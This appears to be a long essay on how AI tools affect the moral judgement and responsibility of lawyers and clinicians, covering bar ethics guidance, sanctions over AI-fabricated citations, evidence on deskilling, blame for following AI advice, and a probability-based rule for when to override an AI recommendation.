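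The experiment shows that accuracy and stated interest are not enough to get lawyers to use a tool, but it cannot show how a prediction affects the moral judgement of lawyers who do use one. The evidence on clinicians is much better because researchers have tested doctors with planted errors. There seems to be no comparable experiment that gives practising lawyers a draft with a missing precedent or an unfair argument and counts how many object. Surveys mostly record how often lawyers use AI, and sanctions cases include only the errors that someone caught.

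### What the bar asks of lawyers

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024 (Muchman, 2024, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The opinion applies the existing Model Rules to generative AI in six areas (2Civility, *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*). It is advisory, and each state's own rules bind its lawyers.

California is considering AI-related changes to its rules of professional conduct for lawyers, mostly in the official comments that explain the rules. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the state Supreme Court asked for this work in August 2025. The bar's ethics committee revised its first proposal after public feedback, and a second comment period closed on August 6, 2026.

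| Duty | Formal Opinion 512 | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and check its output as closely as the tool and task require. Do not leave legal advice or negotiation to the tool alone. | Exercise professional judgement about what goes into the tool and what comes out. Verify authorities cited to clients and other parties. |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering her confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. | Treat entering information into an AI tool as revealing it if this creates a substantial risk of use that breaches confidentiality. |
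| Communication | Tell the client about AI use if she asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision. | Keep considering whether to tell the client, given the tool's novelty, its risks and benefits, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication. |
| Candour to the court | Before filing, correct false citations, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. | Before filing, verify that cited authorities exist and that none is misstated or taken out of context. |
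| Supervision | Set clear policies on AI, and train and oversee the lawyers and staff who use it. | Make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants. |
| Fees | Bill for the time actually spent. Do not normally charge a client for learning to use a tool. | No proposed change. |

The two approaches differ on the missing precedent in the overtime case. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should look for omitted authority as well as false citations. California's proposed comment on candour concerns the authorities a lawyer cites, so the omission would still fall under the older duty to disclose adverse authority the lawyer knows about.

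Both documents leave it to the lawyer's professional judgement whether to press the deadline argument, and the Model Rules acknowledge that rules cannot cover every moral consideration. The duty to communicate could still help his client decide. If he used generative AI to estimate the company's chances at trial, and the estimate affects whether the company settles, under Opinion 512 he should tell the company so.

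### Three signatures and no check

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned lawyers over a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. Webb notes that the invented citations came from an in-house AI tool at Morgan & Morgan, a large personal injury firm. One lawyer had used the tool to add case law to the filing and had not checked the results. The filing also carried the signatures of a colleague at the firm and a local lawyer, neither of whom had read it.

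The court fined the lawyer who drafted the filing $3,000 and removed him from the case. It fined the other two $1,000 each. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into it, and he cannot delegate that duty to a colleague or a tool. Either of the other two could have found grounds to object by looking up a single case, but neither did the reading, so their moral courage was never tested.

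Checking an AI tool's output is not enough if nobody acts on the result. Webb describes a Melbourne lawyer whose case was referred to a regulator in 2024 after a legal AI tool produced false citations. The provider offered human checks and had sent the lawyer corrected information before the hearing, but the court still received the uncorrected list of citations.

These sanctions give lawyers a strong reason to check that the cases they cite exist, but a much weaker reason to look for a missing precedent or reconsider an unfair argument, because a court may never notice either problem.

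### The associate who doubts the filing

Suppose a partner asks an associate, a junior lawyer, to check the motion in the overtime case the evening before it is due. Every cited case is real, but she remembers the precedent about misleading an employee and sees that it is missing. This is a typical test of moral courage in law, and her position is much like Hart's when he questioned the fluids. Someone senior wants her to proceed, there is little time, and speaking up could damage her standing with a person who influences her career.

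Under Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer remains bound by the rules even when she acts on instructions, but she does not break them by following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. If a partner explains that a precedent concerns a different law, and a reasonable lawyer could agree that it need not be disclosed, she may defer to him. His instruction does not protect her if his reason is that the judge will never notice.

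AI makes this harder because the partner may never have seen the precedent that the draft leaves out. If he had written the motion himself, the omission might mean that he had considered the precedent and rejected it. She can reasonably begin by asking whether he considered the case, which gives him a chance to make the judgement and takes less courage than accusing him of hiding something. If he knows that the precedent is directly against the client and still refuses to disclose it, she should refuse to sign the motion and take the problem to another partner or the firm's ethics counsel.

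She can object more easily to an invented case than to a harsh but lawful argument, because she can show that the case does not exist. The company may be entitled to rely on the deadline, and the partner may have already discussed with the client whether doing so is fair. She can ask whether anyone has suggested paying the worker, but she should be open to a good answer, since her discomfort alone does not show that the partner is wrong.

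California's proposed amendments cover managers' AI policies and the supervision of nonlawyer assistants but leave the rule for junior lawyers unchanged. That rule helps the associate only if she notices that the precedent was omitted. She remembered it because she had done this kind of research before, and firms are increasingly giving that research to AI.

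## Does relying on AI weaken moral skill and the sense of responsibility?

A lawyer who leaves legal research to AI from her first week may never learn to notice a missing precedent, and an experienced colleague may lose the habit. Some philosophers expect the same to happen to moral judgement. Their argument is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. The closest evidence is about doctors' skill at finding growths in the bowel, and critics dispute it.

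Research on responsibility is slightly further along. In one experiment, people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice were punished about as much as those who did so on a human's advice. In interviews, some trainee doctors were sure that responsibility stays with the doctor but worried that AI makes doctors feel less responsible.

### How moral skill could fade

Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, argues that information technology can cause moral deskilling. Vallor compares this to what happened to machinists and artisans, whose practical knowledge lost much of its economic value when factories automated their work, while engineering and office jobs called for new skills. Technology could also help people build better moral skills, but Vallor thinks market and cultural forces do not currently favour this. On this view, the loss would be serious because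 people need moral skills before they can develop practical wisdom or a good character.

Vallor's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green applies the argument to AI in general. Green argues that people will hand decisions over to AI, get less practice and lose their moral skill unless they make an effort to keep it.

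Relying on AI can weaken the moral skill of nurses or lawyers only if they get better at moral decisions by making them. Wood and Rebera (2026) describe the Aristotelian version of this idea in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. On this view, people acquire virtues by making the right actions and feelings habitual, not by learning rules. If that is right, nurses who have dealt with many treatment refusals should handle a new one better than nurses with the same years of service who have dealt with few.

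For AI to weaken moral skill, it must also take away occasions to practice it. To check whether it does, researchers would have to count moral decisions instead of tasks. Software that types up a patient's visit removes a task but may leave the doctor with all the same moral decisions, while software that picks out which of the patient's remarks matter does some of the noticing for the doctor.

Finally, for AI to weaken moral skill, the skill must fade without practice. The clearest evidence would be if professionals who had worked with AI for a year missed more moral problems without it than they had before, while colleagues who never had the tool got no worse. Moral skill might last longer than technical skill, because people also use it with their families and friends. But its loss would be harder to detect, because a patient whose fear nobody noticed may never mention it, whereas a missed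 tumour usually causes symptoms eventually.

New occasions for moral judgement could make up for those lost to AI, as new trades did for some of the old. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) doubts that professionals can count on this. It predicts that in many jobs machine expertise, or something that looks like it, will be a tempting substitute for human wisdom, and that automation may no longer eventually create richer work as it did in the past.

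### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by pointing out suspicious spots. The study covered four Polish centres from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021, and the researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after that change.

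Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections to the colonoscopy study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study included only nineteen doctors, so a change in a few of them could move the average. It did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

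The objection about patients can be partly answered. Age and sex matter a great deal, since the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. But when the researchers adjusted for both, the odds after AI were still only 0.69 times the odds before. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the adjustment did not shrink the gap. Other differences between the patients could still explain it. Advanced growths are rarer, and a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in them, which weakens the objection about those growths. The objection about the number of adenomas per colonoscopy is harder to answer.

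Budzyń and colleagues concluded that AI may have had a negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour", a more cautious claim than saying it reduced their skill. The study lasted about seven months, and experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to having software search with them. If so, the habit of searching carefully can weaken well before the knowledge does, and a manager could probably restore the habit more easily.

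Other research on colonoscopy does not settle the matter. According to a media release on Scimex, doctors in many trials found more adenomas with AI, but Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial that found no benefit from the same class of tool. Doctors seem unlikely to come to depend on a tool that doesn't help them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, takes that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time.

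None of this measures moral skill. A laboratory can confirm whether an adenoma is present. The researchers did not record whether the doctors explained the risks properly or stopped when a patient asked them to.

Aviation is a slightly closer comparison. In research cited by Margondai and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Moral sensitivity also depends on keeping track of a situation, so relying on AI could weaken it in a similar way. The evidence on calculators is more encouraging, since reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that they improved pupils' skills. Generative AI might differ from calculators because it composes arguments as well as doing calculations, but Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with early and methodologically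 limited support.

The wider literature is also thin. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) searched specifically for harm and found 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports.

### Saving judgement for the decisions that need it

Delegating to AI might even protect moral judgement. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that tiredness, stress and too many decisions deplete. They write mainly about soldiers, though they say medicine is similar in many ways. They also focus on opaque systems, whose users cannot see how an input leads to an output.

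Their example is a commander who can handle the present threat herself but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She should first look for more predictable software and for colleagues who have time to help. If neither is enough, she may give an opaque system a limited task, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and make the other decisions herself. Similarly, a nurse who lets software draft her notes might have enough attention left to ask the woman with lung disease what she is afraid of.

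Wood and Rebera answer the worry about deskilling by making delegation the exception. Someone should delegate only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before the important decisions are over. They imagine her judgement as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. If she has delegated, she should finish the day close to 0, because anything left over means she delegated decisions she could have made herself. They admit that if the same task is always delegated first, the skill it needs will still fade, and they know of no sure way to prevent that. They hope people will at least gain humanistic skills, such as self-reflection, in exchange for the technical ones.

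This rule is sensible for a commander but hard to follow in a hospital. A nurse who ends her shift with no judgement left is unfit to handle an emergency in the last ten minutes. She also has little say in what to delegate. The commander decides whether to switch the system on, but the sepsis flag fired while Hart was still listening to the ambulance report. Like a public defender's office, the hospital may also fill any time the nurse saves with more work.

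Which task the software takes over also matters. Taking a history teaches a nurse a lot about her patients, including when one of them is hiding something, while filling in a form probably teaches her little. Webb made a similar point about the routine work of junior lawyers. A hospital that wants to free its nurses for moral judgement should therefore be more willing to automate forms than history-taking.

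### Punishment for following an AI's advice

A nurse can keep all her moral skill and still stop feeling that a decision is hers, which would affect her courage. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) discusses a model of moral courage by Baumert and colleagues. In the model, a person has to recognise that something is wrong, feel responsible and able to intervene, and then decide that the benefits of intervening outweigh the drawbacks. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the system may never reach that last step.

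Leib and colleagues tested how observers assign blame. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 points while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to take the selfish or the generous option.

A representative sample of 633 US adults then judged the choices. They knew what the advice had recommended and whether it came from a human or an AI, but did not read the advice itself. For each choice, they could each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point spent took three from the person punished.

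Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. If the person had received selfish advice, they spent 4.34, about a fifth less. If the person had ignored generous advice, they spent 6.12. It made no difference whether the advice came from a human or an AI. After selfish advice, for example, the averages were 4.35 points for a human adviser and 4.33 for an AI.

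People who rejected selfish advice and chose the generous option also received more punishment than people who chose it without advice (2.24 points versus 1.92 when the adviser was human). The difference is small, but it suggests that some people dislike seeing advice ignored even when the result is generous.

The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the person who chose) to 100 (all on the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. Advice from an AI therefore excused the chooser less than advice from a person, but only by about two points, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. They also cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms.

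These results concern the general public and an openly selfish choice. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation usually means well, and a disciplinary board has rules to apply, which the online participants did not. The judges also could not punish the adviser, which may have made them think less about where the advice came from. The experiment does show that people only partly excuse someone for following advice, and don't excuse them more when the adviser is a machine.

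### Feeling less responsible

Leib and colleagues also describe an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people could lie for money. Participants were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they made it themselves. Among those who delegated, people who instructed the AI by setting a goal or choosing its training data were more dishonest than people who had to write explicit rules. Leib and colleagues explain that a vague instruction leaves room for an excuse.

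The lawyer in the overtime case could likewise tell the review tool to protect the company as far as possible. The tool may then withhold the email about the deadline without his ever having to write that instruction. But the experiment only partly applies to decision support, because in it the AI carried out the decision. A lawyer who has to approve each label still has a chance to see what he is doing.

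The evidence on professionals comes mainly from interviews. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany between March and June 2026, eight of whom used AI daily. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor and can't be delegated to an AI. One of them said, "I don't think AI has any morals or ethics, honestly", and thought that ethics "stays completely with us". Several thought it wrong to delegate decisions about values or life and death to AI.

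Seven trainees nevertheless worried that AI could make doctors feel less responsible or shift the decision onto something else. Five of them were also among the eleven who insisted that responsibility stays with the doctor, according to the researchers' list of who said what. Evidently, a doctor can accept that she remains responsible and still doubt that she will always feel that way.

The interviews also hint that trainees who use AI may lose some practice. Nine trainees used AI to check a judgement they had already made, which the researchers describe as getting reassurance from the AI instead of from the trainer. One explained that in a hospital you call the senior physician, but in a medical practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask AI. A good trainer might answer a question about a drug by asking what the patient wants, and a trainee who asks a chatbot may miss that lesson.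 But some of these trainees had nobody else to ask at the time, and six said they still took uncertain cases to colleagues or trainers.

Eleven of the 17 trainees feared a loss of critical thinking, but the interviews did not measure whether this happened. The trainees were volunteers from one German state and may not be typical. They may also have given the answers they thought a responsible doctor should give. The interviews are good evidence that trainees know the official view of responsibility and find it incomplete, but they do not show how responsible anyone feels when making a decision.

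### The moral crumple zone

A doctor can also be held more responsible than she deserves. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the reputation of the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. Blaming the pilots alone ignores how automation had affected their readiness to take over.

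The lawyers who took the blame for the AI's mistakes in the Walmart filing were not in this position, because they could easily have checked it before signing. A physician who relies on an AI summary that leaves out her patient's dread of the ventilator is a better example, at least if she had no time to talk to the patient. She signs the order, but other people chose the software and decided how many patients she would see.

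Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, help explain how such gaps arise. An algorithm's designers must set general rules in advance, so they cannot allow for every situation. Its users know the exceptions from experience, but not every design choice. Each side may then assume that a difficult case is the other's responsibility. In Hart's hospital, the people who built the alert could expect nurses to check for kidney failure, while a busy nurse could assume the protocol already allowed for it.

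Bellenguez and colleagues also divide a decision into posing the question, producing the options and choosing between them. If software does everything except the choosing, the clinician may never see the option she would have preferred, such as dopamine instead of fluids in Hart's case, even though she still appears to be in charge. How much blame she deserves should depend on whether she could have found that option, not just on whether she made the final choice. Courts decide legal liability by their own rules, which may not follow this moral distinction.

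### Are nurses still the moral agents?

Ulrich and colleagues define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and answer for her actions. They think nurses fit this description but current AI systems do not. People can blame an AI for an error, but it has no sense of responsibility when a patient comes to harm. They cite philosophers who make sentience, the capacity to feel, a condition of moral agency, including Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies".

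Others separate the ideas that this argument combines. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders compare artificial agents to rescue dogs. A dog that finds a survivor has done something good, even though it does not understand why and bears no moral responsibility. They conclude that an artificial system can also be a moral agent without being responsible. Daniel Tigard suggests that people could treat an AI as if it were responsible in some settings, and demand that its programmers or users take responsibility even for behaviour they could not have foreseen or controlled.

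Ulrich and colleagues object that Floridi and Sanders seem to define accountability in a way that eliminates it. This objection is too strong, because a handler can remain answerable for a dog even though nobody considers the dog responsible. Tigard's proposal is more worrying for nurses, because a user who must take responsibility for what she could not control is, by definition, in a moral crumple zone.

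But the essay by Ulrich and colleagues carries a similar risk. They write that responsibility for using AI well in a clinical setting lies "squarely" with the human actor, in this case the nurse. The fact that an AI cannot be responsible does not mean that the nurse must be, because the hospital that bought the system, the developers and the people who wrote the protocol are moral agents too.

Their recommendations are better than this argument. They want nurses on the teams that design AI systems, continued monitoring once a system is in use, and clear labels on AI-generated suggestions and summaries. They would not allow AI in nursing care unless the nurse understands how it is being used and keeps her moral agency in the decision. If a hospital meets these conditions, it can fairly hold her responsible for what she does with the AI's recommendation. If it gives her an unexplained flag,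 an order to act on it and no time to check, she is still responsible for what she could have noticed, but the people who set up the work that way are responsible for the rest.

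## When is it right to override the machine?

A nurse is responsible for what she does with an AI's recommendation, so she needs a way to decide when to override it. How she should decide depends on what she disagrees with. If she doubts the system's facts or predictions, she can weigh how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If she disagrees about what matters, she has to reason about values, often with the patient, because a more accurate system would not settle the question.

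### Facts, chances and values

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes an imaginary 75-year-old patient who comes to an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small clot in the lung. Such clots can kill, and the standard treatment is a drug that stops blood from clotting. But the patient has bled from the gut before, which makes the drug riskier, and guidelines don't settle whether a clot this small needs treatment. A hypothetical AI system, about as good as human clinicians at advising on such treatment, recommends the full dose. The physician, Dr Parker, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely.

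Dr Parker may have a fact that the system lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about a bad experience with these drugs. She should find out whether the system already used this information and, if the software allows it, enter anything missing and run it again. A judge is in a similar position if a risk score counts a missed court date against a defendant who turns out to have been in hospital that day.

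She and the system may instead have the same facts but disagree about how likely a serious bleed is. Her confidence is a poor reason to override it, since the bail judges whose overrides raised misconduct may have felt sure too. She needs to know how often she and the system have each been right about similar patients. If she has never tracked her own predictions, she should be slow to prefer them to the system's.

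They may also agree on the facts and the probabilities but disagree about what matters. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations could be cautious, since the full dose guards against another clot and close monitoring guards against a bleed. Whether a clot or a bleed would be worse depends partly on the patient's priorities, so Dr Parker has to ask the patient.

One way to identify a disagreement about values is to imagine that the system has every relevant fact and predicts perfectly. If Dr Parker would still override it, the disagreement is about what matters.

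### A rule for facts and predictions

For disagreements about facts and chances, a simple rule follows from comparing expected harms. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong for this patient, *F* the harm of following it when it is wrong, and *O* the harm of overriding it when it is right. Following has an expected harm of *p* × *F*, and overriding has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *O*. Overriding is better when

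*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O*,

which is the same as

*p* > *O* / (*F* + *O*).

This has the same form as the alert threshold formula, but here *F* is the harm of following bad advice rather than of a false alarm. Both are versions of a treatment threshold that Pauker and Kassirer proposed almost 50 years ago. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write it as 1 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the harm of wrongly failing to act divided by the harm of wrongly acting. For an override, *r* is *F* / *O*.

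Suppose that *F* is 9 and *O* is 3, so the threshold is 3 / 12, or 0.25. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If the system is wrong for 20% of patients and the nurse knows nothing else, she should follow it.

Now suppose she notices something at the bedside that the system did not use. This feature is present in 30% of the patients for whom the system is wrong and 5% of those for whom it is right. Out of 1,000 patients, the system is wrong for 200, and 60 of them have the feature. It is right for the other 800, and 40 of them have it. The system is therefore wrong for 60 of the 100 patients with the feature. That raises *p* to 0.6, which is well above the threshold, so she should override the system.

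The same fact would not justify overriding a much better system. If the system were wrong for only 2% of patients, the fact would raise *p* to about 0.11.

| Situation | *p* | Expected harm of following | Expected harm of overriding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong 20% of the time, no new fact | 0.20 | 1.8 | 2.4 | Follow |
| Same system, with the bedside fact | 0.60 | 5.4 | 1.2 | Override |
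| System wrong 2% of the time, with the bedside fact | 0.11 | 1.0 | 2.7 | Follow |

Nobody does this arithmetic in the middle of a shift, and the harms can rarely be put into numbers. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability and asking how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify overriding. At a *p* of 0.2, overriding makes sense only if wrongly following is more than four times as bad as wrongly overriding. Their example is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. To justify treatment, failing to treat her would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting.

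The hardest part is estimating *p*. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study of 553 medical practitioners who widely overestimated how likely patients were to have a disease. A clinician who makes the same mistake about rare complications will override too often. She will also misjudge *p* if she counts a fact twice, such as by treating kidney disease as new information when the system has already accounted for it. *p* must refer to the recommended action, which in Hart's case was giving the fluids, not diagnosing sepsis.

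Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists four grounds for not deferring to an otherwise reliable system:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Each of these is a reason to think that *p* is higher for this patient than the system's average error rate, but none of them alone shows that *p* is above the rule's threshold.

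The rule also assumes only two choices. Pozzi and colleagues note that Dr Parker could compromise on a shorter course of the drug, repeat a test or look for more evidence. With the invented numbers and no new fact, the expected harm of following the machine is 1.8, so a check that would settle the question is worth making if the delay would do less harm than that.

Kempt and Nagel propose that a physician should always ask another physician when an AI contradicts her diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object that a clot may need treatment before a second physician arrives, and that the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, adds that two physicians could outvote an AI precisely when it has detected something neither of them can see. A second opinion is still a sensible default when there is time and the stakes are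 high, but the colleague should also judge the AI's recommendation, not just break the tie.

### A refusal is not a probability

The woman with severe lung disease who never wants to go on a ventilator again is a different case. Her refusal does not make ventilation less likely to keep her alive, so it gives the doctor no reason to raise *p* if "wrong" means medically wrong.

The doctor could try to fit the refusal into the rule by increasing *F*, since forcing treatment on someone is a serious harm. This works for many preferences. If Dr Parker's patient dreads a bleed much more than a clot, *F* might rise from 9 to 15, and the threshold would fall to about 0.17. Even without a new fact, Dr Parker should then override a system that is wrong 20% of the time.

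But if the doctor only added the refusal to *F* as a strong preference, a sufficiently reliable system or a sufficiently large medical benefit could always outweigh it, and the doctor would end up ventilating a competent woman who had said no. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, hold that a patient may decide even against rational reasons, while a physician may recommend only what makes medical sense. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, similarly explains that a doctor's duty in telling a patient about risks is to enable the patient to act for herself. The refusal therefore limits which options the doctor may choose, and the rule can only compare those that remain.

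When the woman refused ventilation, she may have been talking about months on a ventilator, not the two days she needs, or she may have changed her mind since. The doctor should find out, urgently if necessary. Once it is clear that she understands her situation and still refuses, the doctor's decision should no longer depend on how likely ventilation is to work.

The score estimates a probability, so it doesn't measure how much a defendant is to blame either. If the judge in the car theft case gives the 19-year-old a lighter sentence because he thinks she is less to blame, he should say so. If he writes instead that he doubts the score, he hides a moral judgement behind a factual claim that may be false, and makes it harder for a higher court or the public to argue with him.

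Ethical guidelines often tell professionals to weigh such principles against one another. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on machine learning in clinical decisions, objects that the metaphor of weighing gives little guidance on how to reason. It proposes treating patients as "fellow workers" who help to interpret the system's output. Under this proposal, Dr Parker would tell the patient that the system recommends the full dose, explain why she hesitates, and ask what the patient makes of both risks. The patient might then mention something that changes the prediction as well as the values. The proposal is harder to apply in court, where the defendant has an obvious interest in the result.

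### Should an AI's disagreement lower one's confidence?

A doctor often has reason to be less confident when a well-informed colleague disagrees with her. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) explains that philosophers call such disagreement higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she has judged the evidence. Philosophers dispute whether an AI's disagreement should count in the same way.

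Much of the dispute is about whether an AI can be a peer. Hirmiz uses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition, on which two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and equal in virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. According to the equal weight view, a person should give a peer's assessment the same weight as her own. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes how a clinician could do this with an algorithm, by averaging its probabilities with her own. If she thinks a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of heart failure, and the algorithm gives 20% and 80%, the averages are 45% and 55%.

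Some philosophers think the clinician should go further and defer. Grote and Berens consider this reasonable even when a dermatologist and an algorithm are about equally confident, because the algorithm's developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor has an epistemic obligation to follow an AI that is superior to her, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care. Lange sets out the reasoning behind such views. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing in your own reasons will tend to make you less accurate, so you should replace them with its verdict.

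Lange rejects this, because a user who sets her own reasons aside cannot notice what the AI missed. He thinks she should add its output to her other evidence. In practice, his view is closer to deference than this suggests, since under it she should defer unless one of the four grounds applies. But she has to keep thinking about the case to know whether any of them does.

Hirmiz argues that when nobody can inspect an AI's reasoning, the clinician should treat its opinion as an "epistemic nudge", taking it seriously without yielding to it automatically. She denies that such an AI is the clinician's peer. It may have far more data, but it cannot explain its reasoning and does not recognise the limits of its knowledge. It is not simply the clinician's superior either, because it does not understand how the facts about a patient fit together. Hirmiz compares it to a chess program that calls a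 queen sacrifice a blunder when the player knows that her opponent's whole strategy depends on the queens. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study of clinicians who detect skin cancer, some treated a second opinion from AI like one from a better expert, and others like one from a peer or a "less expert colleague".

An AI's disagreement can matter even if the AI is not a peer. An unexpected blood test result should make a doctor less sure of her diagnosis, even though the test understands nothing. The weight a disagreement deserves depends on how accurate each source is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

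Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If the AI is instead right 95% of the time, they disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the doctor is right in only 4 of those. Her disagreement raises *p* from 5% to about 17%, which is still below the 25% she would need to override when *F* is 9 and *O* is 3. If her opinion rests on the new bedside fact, she should not count the fact and her opinion as separate evidence.

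Agreement between a doctor and an AI also deserves some caution. Pozzi and colleagues warn that both can be wrong, and that the AI's agreement may stop the doctor from looking further. The two are more likely to be wrong together if the AI learned from the judgements of doctors who made the same mistakes.

Hirmiz's point about understanding is stronger when the disagreement is about values. An AI's record of predicting who survives on a ventilator gives it no authority on whether the woman with lung disease should accept one. The equal weight view might apply if a thoughtful colleague disagreed with the doctor about that, but it much less clearly applies to an LLM, because an LLM's moral advice has no agreed record of accuracy and may depend on which model the hospital bought.

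### Information, competence and freedom to deviate

A doctor can override an AI system only if her working conditions allow it. Funer and Wiesing argue that doctors' autonomy is valuable only because it helps them serve patients. If AI support demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, a doctor has no right to ignore it. But she may, and sometimes must, depart from a particular recommendation if she can give reasons why it is not the best one for her patient.

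They set three conditions for this kind of autonomy. The first is sufficient information about the system and its output. The physician needs to know how well the system performs and whether patients like hers were missing from the data, but she does not have to understand every step of the calculation. Without this information, she has no sensible starting point for *p*.

The doctor also needs the competence to combine the recommendation with guidelines, clinical experience and the patient's wishes, and to explain the result. This is difficult when the system gives no reasons. Hirmiz discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which Mary, who has breast cancer, strongly prefers another treatment to the removal of both breasts. The system gives her preferred treatment a low chance of success, and her doctor cannot tell her why. Even a doctor with excellent communication skills could not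 explain the estimate without knowing the reasons for it, so competence depends partly on information.

The third condition is voluntariness, or the freedom to deviate in justified cases. Funer and Wiesing note that no one seems to be calling for physicians to be required to follow AI, but say that fear of legal consequences could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands". Shortages of staff or time can have the same effect, because accepting a recommendation is quicker than reviewing it. Hart had the competence to see what the catheter meant, but the protocol and the charge nurse left him little freedom to act on it.

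Berz reaches a compatible conclusion about English negligence law. A doctor is not obliged to follow an AI just because it has better statistics, since the legal standard is what a reasonable human decision-maker could understand and act on in the circumstances. A duty to rely on the AI arises only if the institution has endorsed it and the doctor has enough information to make an informed judgement. This makes the hospital partly responsible for justifying the system's use, which seems fair, since a doctor on a ward cannot validate software by herself.

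### Can following the machine take courage?

Siding with the machine can also take moral courage, when a considered moral judgement favours it and acting on that judgement is risky. Suppose a senior physician dismisses an AI's warning in front of the whole team. A junior doctor checks the patient, concludes that the warning is probably right, and says the team should act on it. She may lose the senior physician's goodwill, just as Hart might have lost the charge nurse's.

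She might not get much support from her peers either. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. These are stated views, so they do not show what anyone would do on a ward.

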